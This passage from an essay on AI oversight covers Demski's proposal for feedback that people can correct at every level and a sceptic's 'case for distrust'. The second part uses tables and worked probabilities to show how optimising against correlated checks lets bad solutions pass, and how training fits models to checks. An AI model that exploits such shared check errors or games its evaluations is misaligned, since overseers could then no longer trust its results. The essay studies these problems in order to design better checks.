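Even if a ladder of checks met the condition for three steps, that would prove little, because the condition concerns the steps that nobody has taken. There is also no agreed list of those steps. The most plausible exception is a language-model judge given more and more time to reason, since its verdicts might converge. But the estimate would then be unbiased only for the judge's verdict after unlimited reasoning, which could still be far from the truth.

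### Feedback that people can correct at every level

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, suggests giving up the search for a level that anyone has to trust completely. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) starts from how children learn a language. Grammar books have gaps, adults make mistakes, and ordinary speech contains errors. None of these sources defines correct English, yet nearly every child learns to speak it well and can recognise mistakes in all of them. Demski hopes AI systems could learn what people want in a similar way.

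Besides attaching a probability to each piece of feedback, a system should be able to reinterpret old feedback, for instance if it discovers that someone's ratings are worse just before lunch, or that people often write "weird" when they mean "bad". Something then has to judge the reinterpretations. Developers could train the system to do that too, but they would need feedback on how well it did, and that feedback could also be wrong.

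Demski accepts this regress. He thinks people gain something each time they open another level to learning, even though no level is perfect. Since nobody can train infinitely many levels separately, he wants a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at nearly all of them. He also wants people to be able to give feedback on how the system reaches its answers, with no part of it exempt from correction.

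Of the five answers, this is probably the closest to how people improve checks in practice. Scientists improved thermometers and developers repaired Lean's kernel without needing a check that was beyond correction.

The proposal is much less developed as a design for AI. Demski sketched a system that chooses among outputs with a cautious optimiser, and uses similar optimisers to choose that optimiser's goals and settings. By his own account, the system did not meet some of his requirements. A reviewer on the AI Alignment Forum who signs as Jérémy found none of Demski's suggestions for ending the regress satisfactory. If one learner covers all the levels, something still has to judge how it applies its general rules. If the learner examines itself, the result depends heavily on where it starts, and two such learners may reach different conclusions. Jérémy added that the suggestions didn't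 have to be satisfactory, because Demski was setting out problems for research.

People are also limited in the feedback they can give. They may recognise a bad answer but have little useful to say about how a system should learn to interpret feedback about feedback. Demski concedes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels, so he thinks sharing between levels is essential. But sharing can also spread a mistake. A system that wrongly learned to discount critical ratings could apply that lesson to the ratings meant to correct it. Demski recognises this danger and says the system has to start out benign, but developers would still have to check that it does.

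### The case for distrust

Even if the mathematics is correct, a sceptic can object that it treats errors as fixed, whereas training rewards whatever passes the checks. If two checks share even a rare error, a strong enough optimiser will find it, and the checks' agreement will no longer be evidence that a result is correct.

Suppose a task is so hard that every solution an agent produces is bad, and checks A and B each wrongly accept 5% of these solutions. If the checks' errors are independent, 0.25% of the solutions pass both. If the errors are correlated, suppose 1% pass both. The table gives the chance that a bad solution gets through.

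| How the company uses the checks | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 300 attempts and keeps any that pass both | 53% | 95% |
| Selects with A only, then uses B once | 5% | 20% |
| Selects with A only, and tries again whenever B rejects, up to ten times | 40% | 89% |

Independence alone offers little protection in the first row, because 300 attempts make even a rare coincidence likely. It helps much more when the company keeps B out of the selection. That advantage quickly disappears if the company goes back for another solution each time B rejects one, as in the third row, because the company is then using B to select the solution even though nobody trains on it.

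The company therefore has to limit its use of the top check, B. It could decide in advance how many times to use B, record every use, and treat a pass on the tenth try as much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. It could also report B's average verdict on a random sample without using the individual verdicts to choose anything.

Secrecy matters because training can fit a model to a check without using that check, as happened with Wen and colleagues' new judges. A published benchmark can also enter the next model's training data, as SWE-bench Verified did. But outsiders can't find the mistakes in a hidden check. A reasonable compromise would be for an outside evaluator to hold the check and let a few other experts inspect it, though the developer would still learn a little from every result it received.

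The sceptic's other claim, that a check loses its value as a test once developers train on it, is roughly right, but a solution that passes can still be more likely to be good than before. Suppose half of an agent's solutions are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A solution that passes is then 90% likely to be good. Now suppose training on the check raises those pass rates to 95% and 60%, making it a much worse test. If training has also raised the share of good solutions to 95%, a solution that passes is 97% likely to be good. If the share has risen only to 80%, the figure is 86%, lower than before training.

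Training on a good check can therefore be worthwhile even though it spoils the check. But the developer can't easily tell these two outcomes apart, because both look like success: the pass rate rises from 50% to 93% in the first case and to 88% in the second. Only a check that the developer kept out of training can show which case it is.

Independence is the hardest of the three conditions to establish because it can't be determined from the data. A developer can partly test for it by planting faults. If engineers write 200 solutions with known defects, they know the right verdict without any check and can count how many defects the tests and the reviewers both miss. If each check misses 10% of the defects and both miss the same 8%, the reviewers add very little protection against that kind of defect, since independent checks would both miss only about 1%. Finding few shared misses is less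 informative, because engineers can plant only the faults they can think of, and training may produce others.
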